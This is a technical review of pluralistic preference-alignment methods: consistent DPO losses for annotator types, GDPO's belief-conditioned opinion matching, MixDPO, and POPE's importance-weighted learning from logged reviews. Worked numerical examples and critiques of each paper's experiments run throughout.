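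$$-\log\sigma\!\left(K\left[\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right]\right)$$

if all $K$ types prefer $y_w$, and zero if they disagree.

In the summary example, the three types prefer medium to short with probabilities 0.73, 0.05 and 0.73. They all choose medium 2.5% of the time and all choose short 6.9% of the time. The ratio of these rates is $e^{-1}$, where the exponent is the sum of the three reward gaps ($1-3+1$). The factor $K$ in the loss divides this sum by three, which gives the correct average gap of −0.33. Unanimous votes recover the average because the probabilities of independent annotators' choices multiply, and multiplying Bradley-Terry odds adds the reward gaps.

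Only 9.4% of the votes in this example are unanimous, so the loss discards more than 90% of the data. Shirali and colleagues prove that with more than three types, every consistent direct loss must discard the split votes. The case of two types gives some intuition. When the types disagree, the odds that type 1 chose A and type 2 chose B are $e^{\Delta_1-\Delta_2}$. These odds depend on the difference between the two types' gaps, while the average depends on their sum.

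For larger crowds, the proof uses populations in which all but two types are almost certain of their choices, and some of those near-certain types disagree with each other. Only four patterns of votes then have any real chance of occurring, and all four are split votes. For the loss to yield the right policy in every such population, its slope for those patterns must be zero, so a split vote can have no effect on the policy.

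The team tested the loss by fine-tuning Llama 3 8B on HH-RLHF prompts and responses, with simulated annotator types that preferred long, short or medium-length text. They measured how often each method's ranking of a pair matched the true average reward.

| Training data | Separate reward model | DPO's implicit reward |
|---|---|---|
| Each pair judged by one random type | 89.6% | 67.4% |
| Unanimous judgments | 93.9% | 71.7% |

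Unanimous judgments added 4.3 percentage points in both cases. But the simulation lost no pairs to disagreement, because the team resampled the three types' choices for each pair until all three agreed. At the rate in the summary example, this would take about 32 judgments per pair, compared with one in the ordinary dataset, and real annotators might repeat their first answers. The experiment therefore supports the claim that the loss has the right target, but not that it is a good use of an annotation budget.

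In this test, at least, using a separate reward model made a much larger difference than accounting for types. A reward model trained on pooled data ranked pairs correctly 22 percentage points more often than DPO did, and 18 points more often than DPO with unanimous judgments.

### What separate reward models cost

Shirali and colleagues conclude that developers must give up direct optimisation and train a reward model for each type if they want to be consistent without wasting the split votes. Every judgment contributes to the model for its annotator's type, whether or not the other types agreed. The developers can then average the models' scores, use the average to relabel the stored pairs, and train the policy on those pairs with DPO. This needs neither reinforcement learning nor responses from the current policy. PPO could maximise the same average online, but the theorem gives no reason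 to prefer it.

The relabelling has to preserve the size of the average gap. If the response with the higher average always wins, DPO will keep widening the gap, as it does with majority verdicts. Drawing each label with the Bradley-Terry probability for the average gap avoids this, and so does using that probability as a soft label.

The theorem does not show that explicit reward models are the only option. It covers losses that depend on the responses only through the policy and the reference model. Training a separate DPO policy for each type also uses every judgment, and each of these policies contains an implicit reward. If $\pi_u$ is the optimal policy for type $u$, the policy that maximises average reward is

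$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\prod_{u}\pi_u(y\mid x)^{1/K}.$$

The ensemble that Chidambaram and colleagues train could therefore supply the scores for relabelling. Both routes need a separate model of each type's preferences, in either form.

Either way, the amount to train and store grows with the number of types. Ten types require ten models, or at least ten specialised parts of one model. A type that makes up 5% of the crowd supplies only 5,000 of 100,000 comparisons, so its estimates are less reliable than those for larger types. Shirali and colleagues did not include separate reward models in their experiments, so they did not measure how well the recommended approach works with limited data.

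Sharing parameters between the models can reduce the resources they require. *Personalized Alignment Revisited* (2026) studies users who share one representation of responses but weigh its parts differently. It examines when a diverse population reveals the parts that matter for individual recommendations. Diversity can be an obstacle, but it can also provide useful information if, and only if, the users' weights vary in enough directions.

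The procedure also assumes that developers know each annotator's type or can infer it. A questionnaire might not capture the differences that matter, and inferring types from choices brings back the identifiability problem. Chidambaram and colleagues acknowledge that real preferences probably lie on a continuous spectrum, so any number of types would be an approximation. If people within a type disagree with each other, its reward model has the same flaw as the pooled one, on a smaller scale.

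Even with perfect reward models, the policy can collapse onto one response. In the example with responses X and Y, half the crowd prefers X and half prefers Y, but with $\beta=0.1$ and a reference model that gives both equal probability, the best policy gives X 99% of the time. Shirali and colleagues warn against using such a policy, which they regard as a tool for making decisions, to elicit or represent a population's preferences.

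## December 2024 onward: matching a group's opinions from fixed data

A policy that maximises average reward can end up giving only one response even when its reward models are perfect. Yao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *No Preference Left Behind*, dropped the reward model and trained the policy to match a stated distribution of opinions. Their offline method, Group Distributional Preference Optimization (GDPO), learns from stored preference pairs and from counts of how many people hold each opinion. "Group" here means people, such as one country's survey respondents, unlike in GRPO.

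### How opposite pairs offset each other

Suppose 70 of 100 judgments prefer response A to response B and 30 prefer B to A. The DPO loss depends on the two responses only through the reward margin

$$m=\beta\log\frac{\pi(A\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(A\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(B\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(B\mid x)}.$$

Each judgment for A contributes $-\log\sigma(m)$ and each judgment for B contributes $-\log\sigma(-m)$, so the average loss is

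$$-0.7\log\sigma(m)-0.3\log\sigma(-m).$$

*Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) uses the same expression with soft labels, putting a predicted probability in place of the 0.7.

At $m=0$, each judgment for A raises the margin by the same amount that each judgment for B lowers it. The 30 judgments for B cancel 30 of the 70 for A, and the other 40 raise the margin. As $m$ grows, each judgment for A raises it less and each judgment for B lowers it more, until their total effects cancel at $m=\ln(0.7/0.3)=0.847$. With a 50/50 split, the margin stays at zero.

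Yao and colleagues argue that this cancellation skews DPO towards the majority. To check, they split their test pairs by whether the accepted response expressed the most or least common opinion on its question. During DPO training, margins rose for the most common opinions but stayed negative and fell further for the least common ones.

This result is partly arithmetic, because when the majority and the minority judge the same two responses, the minority's margin is exactly $-m$. A policy that fits a 70/30 split perfectly therefore has a minority margin of −0.847, so a negative margin is not a failure in itself. The harm comes from the preference collapse that a small $\beta$ causes. At $\beta=0.1$, which Yao and colleagues used, a margin of 0.847 multiplies the reference model's odds by about 4,800.

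### Choosing a belief, then writing the response

GDPO splits the policy's task in two. The model first picks a belief, which Yao and colleagues define as a degree of agreement with some stance, and then writes a response that expresses it. If $b$ is a belief, the probability of a response is

$$p_\theta(y\mid x)=\sum_{b}p_\theta(b\mid x)\,p_\theta(y\mid b,x).$$

In practice, the model produces a special token for the class of belief, then a short description such as "Somewhat good job", then the response itself. Training adds two losses together. The calibration loss is

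$$\mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta(b_{[0]}\mid x)\,\|\,p^*\big)-\log p_\theta(b\mid x),$$

where $b_{[0]}$ is the belief token and $p^*$ is the target distribution. The first term is zero when the model's token probabilities equal the target. The second trains the model to produce the belief text in each training example.

The other loss is DPO with the belief $b_c$ of the person who made the judgment added to the input:

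$$-\log\sigma\big(m(b_c)\big),\qquad m(b)=\beta\log\frac{p_\theta(y_c\mid x,b)\;p_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_r\mid x,b)}{p_\theta(y_r\mid x,b)\;p_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_c\mid x,b)},$$

where $y_c$ is the accepted response, $y_r$ is the rejected one, and $m(b)$ is the reward margin between them given belief $b$.

One question in their data asks whether people associate being nationalistic with Americans. About 71% of respondents answered yes and 29% no, or roughly 70/30. Suppose the model initially gives the "yes" token a probability of 0.9. The KL term is then $0.9\ln(0.9/0.7)+0.1\ln(0.1/0.3)=0.116$, and it falls to zero as the probability falls to 0.7. Of every 100 preference pairs, 70 include the belief "yes" and favour a response that says yes, while 30 include the belief "no" and favour the opposite. The two sets of pairs no longer push a single margin in opposite directions, because they train the model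 on different inputs. Both margins can rise, and in the experiments both did. A small $\beta$ now makes each response follow its belief more strictly, without changing how often the model picks each belief.

The final proportions also depend on how often responses in the second step express the chosen belief. If 95% do and the rest express the opposite, the model argues for "yes" $0.7\times0.95+0.3\times0.05=68\%$ of the time. If only 60% do, the share drops to 54%.

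GDPO is designed to match proportions of opinions instead of maximizing average reward, so the theorem that a consistent direct loss must discard split votes does not apply to it. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) notes that pairwise comparisons can be insufficient without the kind of information that the belief labels supply. GDPO needs only a little more computation than DPO, with an epoch of training GPT-2 Large taking 15.5 minutes instead of 13.3.

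### Three countries and 692 films

The main experiments used GlobalOpinionQA, a collection of multiple-choice survey questions with the share of each country's respondents who chose each answer. Yao and colleagues took 469 questions for the United States, 219 for Pakistan and 162 for South Africa. GPT-3.5 rewrote each question in several conversational styles and wrote a response for every answer option. For each preference pair, the team drew the accepted opinion in proportion to the country's answers and picked the rejected one at random from the rest.

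They trained GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters) and Pythia-2.8B separately for each country. The table gives the average Jensen-Shannon distance between the model's belief probabilities and the survey's. "Imitation" is supervised fine-tuning on the accepted responses, and DPO and GDPO both start from the resulting model. The last column gives the share of GDPO's responses that, according to GPT-4o, expressed the belief the model had just picked.

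| Country and model | Imitation | DPO | GDPO | GDPO responses matching belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, GPT-2 Large | 0.261 | 0.385 | 0.188 | 62.7% |
| United States, Pythia-2.8B | 0.122 | 0.352 | 0.068 | 58.2% |
| Pakistan, GPT-2 Large | 0.263 | 0.370 | 0.187 | 46.5% |
| Pakistan, Pythia-2.8B | 0.126 | 0.328 | 0.083 | 57.1% |
| South Africa, GPT-2 Large | 0.295 | 0.482 | 0.185 | 53.7% |
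| South Africa, Pythia-2.8B | 0.137 | 0.386 | 0.087 | 58.8% |

If survey respondents split 70/30 on a question, a model that splits 78/22 has a distance of about 0.07, and one that splits 90/10 has a distance of about 0.2. A model that always gives the majority's answer has a distance of 0.34 or 0.41, depending on the base of the logarithm, so Wu and Bodhwani ask researchers to state the base. By this measure, GDPO with Pythia comes close to the survey, and DPO looks much like a model that always gives the majority's answer.

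DPO did worse than the imitation model it started from, as the formulas predict. The team made pairs so that an opinion with share $p_i$ beats one with share $p_j$ in a fraction $p_i/(p_i+p_j)$ of the pairs that compare them. These preferences follow a Bradley-Terry model whose scores are the logarithms of the shares. With one response per opinion, an exactly fitted DPO policy multiplies the reference model's probability for each opinion by $p_i^{1/\beta}$, which is $p_i^{10}$ at $\beta=0.1$. With $\beta=1$ and a reference model that gave all opinions equal probability, DPO would have reproduced the survey. The experiment therefore shows that DPO fails at a standard setting, but it doesn't show that stored pairs lack the information needed to match the survey.

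Yao and colleagues also trained with each loss alone. The calibration loss greatly reduced the distance, but the conditioned DPO loss did not. The matching therefore comes from supervised training on known proportions, which requires no reinforcement learning or fresh samples from the policy.

However, the distance measures only the beliefs the model picks. Between 37% and 54% of GDPO's responses did not clearly express the chosen belief, so readers might see quite different proportions of beliefs in the responses. The synthetic data may be part of the cause. In the example about nationalism, the response GPT-3.5 wrote for "yes" describes nationalism as divisive and casts doubt on whether all Americans embrace it, and the one for "no" is just as evasive.

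The team also gave GPT-4o five example answers in the prompt, without further training, and measured distances of 0.53 to 0.55. They ran it at temperature 0, which makes a model choose its likeliest output, so the result is weak evidence of how well a larger model could represent a population. In one sample, GDPO answered that the European Union was doing a very bad job of responding to climate change, a view held by 8% of respondents. A calibrated model should give that answer about one time in twelve, but many badly calibrated models would too, so a single sample is not much evidence of calibration.

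The second task used real text. For 692 films, the model received the title, genre and plot, predicted a rating from one to five stars, and wrote a review to match. The target was the distribution of ratings from Amazon users, and the rejected response in each pair was another user's review of the same film with a different rating. For both models, GDPO came closer to this target than imitation or DPO, though the paper shows the distances only in a chart. Its reviews also matched their ratings most often, as judged by GPT-4o mini. That judge recovered users' star ratings from their reviews with only 70% accuracy, so the team merged one star with two and four with five, which raised its accuracy to 88%. With the ratings merged, the test can't distinguish a four-star review from a five-star one.

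Real ratings are noisy targets too, so a model that matches them exactly is partly fitting chance and problems unrelated to the film. For one documentary the listed shares are 12%, 0%, 6%, 29% and 53%, which is what 17 ratings would give. With that few ratings, the 53% has a standard error of about 12 percentage points. In a one-star review of another film, the reviewer complains that the disc skipped.

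### What the method needs beforehand

GPT-2 Large and Pythia-2.8B were already small and old in 2024, so GDPO's advantage over DPO may not carry over to the models people use now. Pythia-2.8B also had about twelve times as much survey-based training data as GPT-2 Large, so its better results can't be attributed to size alone. The US data for Pythia contain 176,905 training examples made from 469 questions, or about 377 per question. If the test prompts rephrase those questions, a low distance shows that the model learned the survey's answers, but not that it can predict opinion on new questions.

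The method also needs a list of possible beliefs. The survey options and star ratings provided one, but the team still had to map 373 different survey answers onto six tokens, so "Next 20 years", "Fairly strong" and "Keep troops in Iraq" all share the same token.

Most preference datasets have no such list. Yao and colleagues sketch a way to build one for HH-RLHF. They had GPT-4o write conflicting statements that might explain the choices in 300 pairs, and GPT-4 reduced these to 23, including one against promoting illegal activities. An annotator's choice then counts as agreement or disagreement with a statement. In one of their examples, a user asks for help robbing a casino. The chosen response calls it a bad idea, and the rejected one suggests writing a Python script. An annotator who preferred the second response would count as disagreeing with the statement against promoting illegal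 activities, but might just have found the answer funny. Inferring beliefs this way would bring back the problem of hidden context, because the context would be a language model's guess.

Wang, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *A-IPO*, object to this reliance on beliefs supplied from outside and propose inferring each user's intention from the prompt. They reran GDPO on the same two base models with an extended version of GlobalOpinionQA. With GPT-2 Large as the base model, GDPO won 49.3% of comparisons and DPO won 48.8%. With Pythia, the figures were 45.3% and 44.2%. These differences are tiny, but win rate is the wrong test for a method designed to give unpopular answers some of the time. Wang and colleagues did not measure how closely the models' answers matched the survey, so their results neither confirm nor contradict the main finding.

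Training may not be necessary to estimate a population's distribution of opinions. *Demographic Pluralism* (2026) estimates opinion distributions on GlobalOpinionQA at inference time, using four open-weight models and no training on opinion data. It generates answers from many demographic perspectives and combines them using demographic data on the population. This removes the need for a survey on each topic, but the answers depend on assumptions about each group already built into the model.

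### Whether a model should reproduce a population's opinions

Rafailov and colleagues' objection that a model should not repeat popular misconceptions applies to GDPO when its target is a plain count of opinions. *Express Your Doubts* (Wagner and Abend, 2025) gives an example using rounded figures from a 2022 survey of American adults, in which 80% say the Earth is round, 10% say it is flat, and 10% are unsure. A model perfectly calibrated to these figures would tell one user in ten that the Earth is flat. Wagner and Abend prefer a single answer that describes the split and where the evidence points.

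They also object to matching when no belief is false and every opinion is legitimate, because a user who asks once hears one opinion, stated with confidence, and never learns that others exist. Only someone who samples the model many times sees the variety.

The case for matching is strongest when such sampling is the purpose. Sorensen and colleagues list uses such as simulating populations and testing survey questions before fielding them. A simulated survey would be wrong if it left out people who think the Earth is flat. *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026) similarly accepts proportional matching for social simulation, but warns that it may amplify existing biases where a model's answers carry normative weight.

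GDPO's target, $p^*$, does not have to be a count. Yao and colleagues allow people to fix it in advance for fairness and suggest controlling it on safety topics so that the model expresses only safe beliefs. Sorensen and colleagues similarly propose matching proportions only within a window of reasonable answers. If developers remove the flat-Earth answer and rescale the rest, the target becomes 89% round and 11% unsure.

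Editing the target deals with false and harmful opinions, but each user still sees only one of the remaining views. Because GDPO's belief probabilities are explicit, a developer could report the split in one answer instead of sampling a single belief, though Yao and colleagues did not test this. Wagner and Abend distrust probabilities read from a model's tokens, but they make an exception for an estimator trained for the purpose, and GDPO's calibrated belief token arguably qualifies.

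Someone still has to choose the target, and by default that is whoever trains the model. Ratto, Moturu and Silver (2026), in *Socially Grounded Agentic AI*, argue that even a plain count of opinions involves a policy choice, since the relevant population could be all users, a local community, experts or people whom institutions have historically ignored. Counted opinions also reflect inequalities in who gets heard. Ratto and colleagues suggest weighting views by expertise and equity as well as prevalence, telling users whose views went into an answer, and perhaps letting users choose the population.

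Public deliberation could give these choices more legitimacy. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) treats whose values count as a governance question, to be settled with input from the people affected. Its example is Collective Constitutional AI, which drew a model's guiding principles from public deliberation. But GDPO needs a distribution for every question, which general principles don't supply, and no assembly could vote on thousands of distributions. The public could more realistically set rules, such as which surveys to use and when an opinion falls outside the range, and leave developers to apply them.

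Wu and Bodhwani ask developers to say whether they are estimating a human distribution or deliberately changing it. A small distance to an unedited survey is evidence that the model represents the respondents, but if the target has been edited, the score shows only that the model follows the editors.

### A distribution over strength of preference

Imai, Heydari and colleagues (2026), in *MixDPO*, put a distribution in a different place. In DPO, the constant $\beta$ determines how sharply the probability of a choice responds to a difference between two responses, and it is the same for every judgment. Yet two annotators may both prefer A, one firmly and the other only just. Economists have long handled this with mixed logit models, in which the sensitivity varies from one choice to another. MixDPO applies the idea to the DPO loss:

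$$-\log\mathbb{E}_{\beta\sim p(\beta)}\big[\sigma(\beta\,\Delta)\big],$$

where $\beta\,\Delta$ is the usual DPO reward margin.

Training adjusts the distribution $p(\beta)$ together with the policy, using only stored pairs. One version gives $\beta$ a log-normal distribution and approximates the average with 16 random draws per update. The other uses a gamma distribution, for which the average has an exact formula. The log-normal version increased training time by about 2%, and the gamma version by about 10%.

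Suppose $\beta$ is equally likely to be 0.02 or 0.18, so that its mean is the usual 0.1. If $\Delta=20$, standard DPO predicts that the preferred response wins 88% of the time, and the mixture predicts 79%. A judgment that goes against the policy's ranking is therefore more probable under the mixture and adds less to the loss.

This does not give minority opinions a share of the output. Because $\beta$ is always positive, all simulated annotators prefer the same response and differ only in how strongly they prefer it. Imai and colleagues acknowledge that they model the strength of preferences and not their direction. The mixture can also increase the majority's lead. To fit a 70/30 split, DPO with $\beta=0.1$ needs $\Delta=8.47$, while this mixture needs about 9.7, which multiplies the reference model's odds by about 16,000 instead of 4,800.

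The team trained Pythia-2.8B and Llama-3.2-1B on three datasets. PRISM has more than 1,500 annotators with recorded demographics and values, and many of its prompts are controversial. Community Alignment has judgments from 3,196 annotators across several cultures, though the team used only the English part. HH-RLHF, which has about 115 annotators and less visible disagreement, was the comparison case. The learned variance of $\beta$ was generally highest for Community Alignment and lowest for HH-RLHF, as expected if the variance tracks the variety of judgments.

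The headline gain of 11.2 points is the difference in win rate between the gamma version and DPO for Pythia-2.8B on PRISM. GPT-4 Turbo compared each trained model's responses with those of the supervised model that preference training started from. DPO won 51.1% of the time and the gamma version won 62.3%. A fuller table in the appendix gives 58.7% and 64.0% for the same two settings, a gap of only 5.3 points. For Llama on PRISM, the gain was 2.9 points. On HH-RLHF, the gamma version did much worse than DPO (58.2% versus 69.3% with Pythia), and the log-normal version did slightly better.

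Win rate measures how often a single judge model picks a policy's response, so it cannot show whether the policy reflects a divided population. Imai and colleagues therefore also measured how much more probable the policy made the response that annotators preferred, averaged over subgroups such as age and education. On PRISM, both versions scored better than DPO on this measure. But a loss that needs a larger $\Delta$ to fit the same votes tends to raise these margins anyway, so the improvement is weak evidence that the policy serves minority groups better.

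## September 2025: learning from logged feedback with importance weights

GDPO requires data on how many people hold each opinion, which nobody has collected for most topics. Websites have another kind of evidence: reviews and answers that people wrote, with readers' votes on them. In *Pluralistic Off-policy Evaluation and Alignment*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025) train language models on such logs with a method called Pluralistic Off-Policy Evaluation (POPE). The method is offline, so it collects no new judgments. "Off-policy" means that the logged responses came from a source other than the policy being trained, and POPE tries to correct for this with importance weights. Importance weighting is a sound idea, but POPE's version of it is flawed, and most of its evaluation measures how varied the responses are rather than whether their proportions match people's.

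### Reweighting old feedback

Suppose an old model answered users' questions and the users voted on its answers. A developer wants to know how many votes a new model would get, without deploying it. Bhargava, Jain and colleagues (2024), in *Off-Policy Evaluation from Logged Human Feedback*, posed this problem for language models. The basic tool is inverse propensity scoring, where the propensity of a response is the probability that the old model (the logging policy, $\pi_0$) gave it. With $n$ logged responses $y_i$ and rewards $r_i$, the estimate for a new policy $\pi$ is

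$$\hat R(\pi)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{\pi(y_i\mid x_i)}{\pi_0(y_i\mid x_i)}\,r_i.$$

A response with probability 0.02 under the old model and 0.2 under the new one gets a weight of 10. It appears in the log a tenth as often as it would under the new model, so each appearance counts ten times. The estimate is exactly right when averaged over many possible logs, because $\pi_0$ cancels.

An estimate from a single log can be far off. If every appearance of this response earns one vote, its true contribution is 0.2. The response appears twice on average in a log of 100 responses. But there is a 13% chance that it never appears, which makes its estimated contribution zero, and a 14% chance that it appears at least four times, which makes the estimate 0.4 or more. The standard error is 0.14, compared with 0.04 for 100 responses sampled from the new model, so the developer would need about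 twelve times as many logged responses for the same precision.

Long texts make this much worse because the weight of a text is the product of the weights of its tokens. If the new model makes every token of a 200-token response 5% more probable, the weight is about 17,000, and if it makes every token 5% less probable, the weight is about 0.00004. *OTROPE* (Xiang, Zhang and Cai, 2026) shows that when the two models rarely produce the same texts, nearly all the weights are close to zero and a few are enormous, so the votes usually have almost no effect on the estimate, but occasionally one response dominates it. *On-Policy and Off-Policy Learning for Large Action Spaces* (2026) describes the same problem for any system that chooses among thousands or millions of actions.

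The weights also require the old probabilities. Netflix chooses its artwork partly at random and records the exact probability of each choice when it makes it, according to *Multimedia Asset Personalization via Multimodal Embeddings at Netflix* (2026). *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users* (2025) had to estimate these probabilities with classifiers, but its system chose only a tool and a style, and the paper reports how well calibrated the classifiers were. Nobody knows the probability that a person would write a particular film review, and Huang and colleagues don't explain how they estimated it.

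### Opinions that nobody logged

A response that the old model never gave contributes nothing to the estimate. Sachdeva, Su and Joachims (2020), in *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support*, prove that the resulting error equals the reward that the new model would have earned from such responses. In the car-free streets example, if the new model argues for keeping current access 20% of the time, users value that argument at 1, and the old model never made it, the estimate is 0.2 too low, no matter how many logs are collected from the old model.

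When rewards are positive, as with votes, training on the estimate does not reward a policy for expressing the missing opinion. Negative rewards cause the opposite error, making unrecorded responses look better than recorded ones.

A language model gives nearly every text some probability, but a response with a probability of one in a billion will in practice be missing from any log. The estimate is then correct only on average over all possible logs, most of which nobody will ever collect.

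Sachdeva and colleagues tested three ways to handle responses missing from the log: forbidding them, estimating their rewards from similar responses, and keeping the policy away from them. The last worked particularly well for maximising reward, but it suits pluralism poorly because it keeps the missing opinions out. Only estimating their rewards could let them in. *Combining Online Learning and Offline Learning for Contextual Bandits with Deficient Support* (2021) concludes that when many responses are missing, offline data alone cannot remove the bias unless a model has learned all the rewards. This supports collecting fresh data, but that data must include people's judgments, because sampling a missing opinion from the policy doesn't show how people would vote on it.

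### Votes plus entropy

For each prompt $x_t$, POPE takes $K$ logged responses $a_{t,i}$ with votes $\eta_{t,i}$. One reward is the total of the votes. The other is entropy, which is meant to stop the policy from concentrating on a few popular responses. (The definition of the entropy reward lacks its minus sign and would reward concentration, but the estimator restores it.) The objective that Huang and colleagues maximise is

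$$\hat V(\pi)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\sum_{i=1}^{K}w_{t,i}\big[\eta_{t,i}-\log\pi(a_{t,i}\mid x_t)\big],$$

where the importance weight $w_{t,i}$ is $\pi$ divided by $\pi_0$ for that response. The gradient is

$$\nabla\hat V=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\sum_{i=1}^{K}w_{t,i}\,\nabla\log\pi(a_{t,i}\mid x_t)\,\big[\eta_{t,i}-\log\pi(a_{t,i}\mid x_t)-1\big].$$

Training pushes a response up as long as the last bracket is positive, which means $\pi$ is below $e^{\eta-1}$. This limit is 0.37 for a response with no votes and at least 1 for a response with one or more, so training never directly pushes down a response that has a vote. Such a response can lose probability only because others gain it.

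If $\pi$ is a true probability, the best policy gives each response a probability proportional to $e^{\eta}$, which is the preference-matching policy of Xiao and colleagues with votes in place of Bradley-Terry scores. Without the entropy term, the best policy always gives the most popular response, although Huang and colleagues write that maximising votes effectively matches the policy to the distribution of human feedback. With the entropy term, a response with ten votes is $e^5\approx148$ times as likely as one with five. Using the logarithm of the votes would make it twice as likely. Huang and colleagues do not state how they scaled the votes for training, so it is unclear how much of the spread in human preferences the policy keeps.

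### A score that is not a probability

In POPE, $\pi(a\mid x)$ is not the probability of the response. To compare texts of different lengths, Huang and colleagues take the geometric mean of the token probabilities:

$$\pi(a\mid x)=\exp\Big(\frac{1}{|a|}\sum_{h=1}^{|a|}\log p(a_h\mid a_{<h},x)\Big),$$

where $|a|$ is the number of tokens. This tames the weights. The 200-token response whose tokens each became 5% more probable now has a weight of 1.05 instead of 17,000. But the weights no longer correct for how often each response was logged. Take a response of two tokens, each with probability 0.1 under the old model and 0.5 under the new one. Its true probability rises from 0.01 to 0.25, so its weight should be 25. POPE gives it 5, and its average contribution is 0.05 when it should be 0.25.

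The scores also don't have to sum to one. If a model has memorised 100 reviews of 200 tokens each and recites each of them 1% of the time, every review scores 0.98, and the scores add up to about 98. With true probabilities, a policy can raise the probability of one response only by lowering that of others, and this constraint produces the optimum proportional to $e^{\eta}$. With POPE's scores, a policy can raise the scores of almost all the logged responses at once.

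With these scores, the entropy term $-\log\pi$ also becomes the average unpredictability per token. A policy could score well on it by varying its wording while always expressing the same opinion.

### What the theorem establishes

Huang and colleagues define the vote term with one weight for the whole set of $K$ responses. Their theorem states that the estimate with this weight is never smaller than the objective with separate weights. A small example contradicts it. Suppose the old model gives each of two responses a probability of 0.2, and the new model gives them 0.4 and 0.1. The separate weights are then 2 and 0.5. If only the first response has a vote, the vote term is 2 with separate weights. With one weight for the set, it is 1.25 by the definition in the main text and 1 by the product used in the proof. In both cases, the supposed lower bound is larger than the quantity it bounds.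 The entropy terms are the same on both sides, so they don't affect the comparison.

The weaker claim that the product and separate versions are equal on average is true if the responses are independent draws and the probabilities are genuine. Every weight then averages to 1, so multiplying one response's weight by the others' leaves the average unchanged. This justifies the separate weights better than the published proof, which derives a correct lower bound from Jensen's inequality (relating the average of a logarithm to the logarithm of an average) but then reaches the claimed result by a step that does not follow. Either way, the justification fails once length-normalised scores replace probabilities.

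The theorem does not involve variance, although the abstract describes it as a lower bound on the estimators' variance. A developer worried about noisy estimates would want an upper bound anyway.

### Mixed results on real reviews

In the controlled test, Huang and colleagues sampled prompts that ask for a description of something, and GPT-4o wrote reference responses in different styles, such as academic, poetic and humorous. The references therefore differ in tone, not in opinion. Coverage is the share of references for which at least one of the model's responses has an embedding similarity above 0.8. (An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text's meaning.)

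POPE scored 0.551, against 0.503 for the untrained base model, 0.469 for DPO and 0.449 for supervised fine-tuning. Each score matches a whole number divided by 147, which suggests a test of 49 prompts with three references each. If so, POPE covered 81 references and the base model covered 74.

The other tests used reviews written by people. Huang and colleagues trained on film discussions from Reddit and also tested on Amazon reviews. Nobody rated the responses. "Helpfulness" is a response's similarity to human reviews, weighted by the reviews' votes, and "relevance" is the response's similarity to the product description. The table gives the results on Amazon film reviews before and after POPE training.

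| | Llama 3 | Qwen 3 | Phi-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 29.17 → 25.54 | 26.71 → 28.74 | 25.89 → 29.52 |
| Relevance | 57.71 → 48.38 | 49.44 → 50.21 | 59.04 → 67.49 |
| Distinct word pairs | 43.16 → 43.85 | 32.47 → 39.05 | 45.47 → 55.23 |
| Estimated policy value | 0.357 → 0.401 | 0.353 → 0.378 | 0.468 → 0.563 |

Phi-3.5 improved on every measure. Llama 3 got worse on both measures of quality, although the text of the paper describes its fall in helpfulness from 29.17 to 25.54 as an increase. The text also gives Llama's final policy value as 0.4321, but the table gives 0.4008. For Qwen, DPO clearly beat POPE on relevance (60.78) and distinct word pairs (46.42). The text claims that POPE had the highest policy value for every model on music and video game reviews, but for Qwen on music it had the second lowest, 0.4175 against 0.4248 for the base model.

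The estimated policy value is weak evidence of a better policy anyway, because POPE trains the policy to increase it. On Reddit, Llama's value rose from 0.417 to 0.851 while its helpfulness fell from 23.77 to 23.19.

POPE achieved higher coverage of human reviews than fine-tuning or DPO on all four review datasets, for both models shown. But fine-tuning used only the top-voted review of each product, and DPO used only the top and bottom ones. POPE learned from more of the reviews, which should itself raise coverage. Huang and colleagues did not compare POPE with ordinary fine-tuning on the same reviews, sampled in proportion to their votes, which would have shown whether the importance weights add anything.

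Huang and colleagues' case study is weak support for the method. They present the POPE model's review of a box set of the sixth season of a children's cartoon as more complete, but the review lists the series' original pilot and a feature film among the episodes.

### Coverage, entropy and agreement

Huang and colleagues also report a "distributional alignment" score, on which POPE got 0.576 and the base model 0.569. They compute it by turning the similarities between the model's responses and the references into a distribution over references, then dividing that distribution's entropy by the maximum possible. They compare the score to the Jensen-Shannon divergence, but it measures something different because the calculation doesn't use a human distribution.

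For example, if people split 80/10/10 among three opinions, a model that matches them exactly has a normalised entropy of 0.58. A model that gives 80% to one of the minority opinions and 10% to each of the others also has 0.58. A model that ignores people's opinions and gives each a third scores 1, the maximum. Wu and Bodhwani point out more generally that high entropy can reflect unsupported uncertainty as easily as real disagreement, and that a concentrated distribution is correct where people agree.

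The score also depends on how many responses the evaluator samples, because the formula adds up the similarities and then exponentiates the sum. If the responses have an average similarity of 0.6 to one reference and 0.5 to another, the first reference gets 2.7 times the weight of the second with five responses and 22,000 times the weight with fifty.

Evaluations from 2026 measure these properties separately. *Evaluating Pluralism in LLMs through Latent Perspectives* (Majer, Šnajder and Tutek, 2026) grouped the sentences of human book reviews into clusters of similar points, then measured how many clusters a model's reviews reached and how far its proportions were from people's. Raising the sampling temperature of Llama 3.1 8B from 0.7 to 1.5 increased coverage from 64% to 76% and reduced the divergence from 0.25 to 0.23, but it also lowered normalised entropy from 0.77 to 0.74. The model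 would therefore score as less aligned on a measure like POPE's, even though its reviews had become more like people's.

A set of reviews can also cover most of the points with little variety in how it combines them. Gemini 2.5, prompted with many different personas, covered 98% of the clusters. But when Majer and colleagues grouped whole reviews by the combination of points they made, Gemini covered only 34% of the groups, compared with 98% for a held-out set of human reviews.

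A model can also raise its coverage by producing more text of every kind, including opinions that nobody holds. Wu and Bodhwani therefore pair coverage with validity, the share of the model's viewpoints that people support. Yang, Wenger and So (2026), in *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge*, measured something similar in a task that asks for unusual uses of everyday objects. Raising the temperature from 0.3 to 1.0 increased average coverage of human answers from 21% to 50%, while the share of model answers that fell within the human range dropped from 97% to 92%. A second sample of people, of the same size, covered 89%. POPE's 55% is hard to judge without such a baseline.

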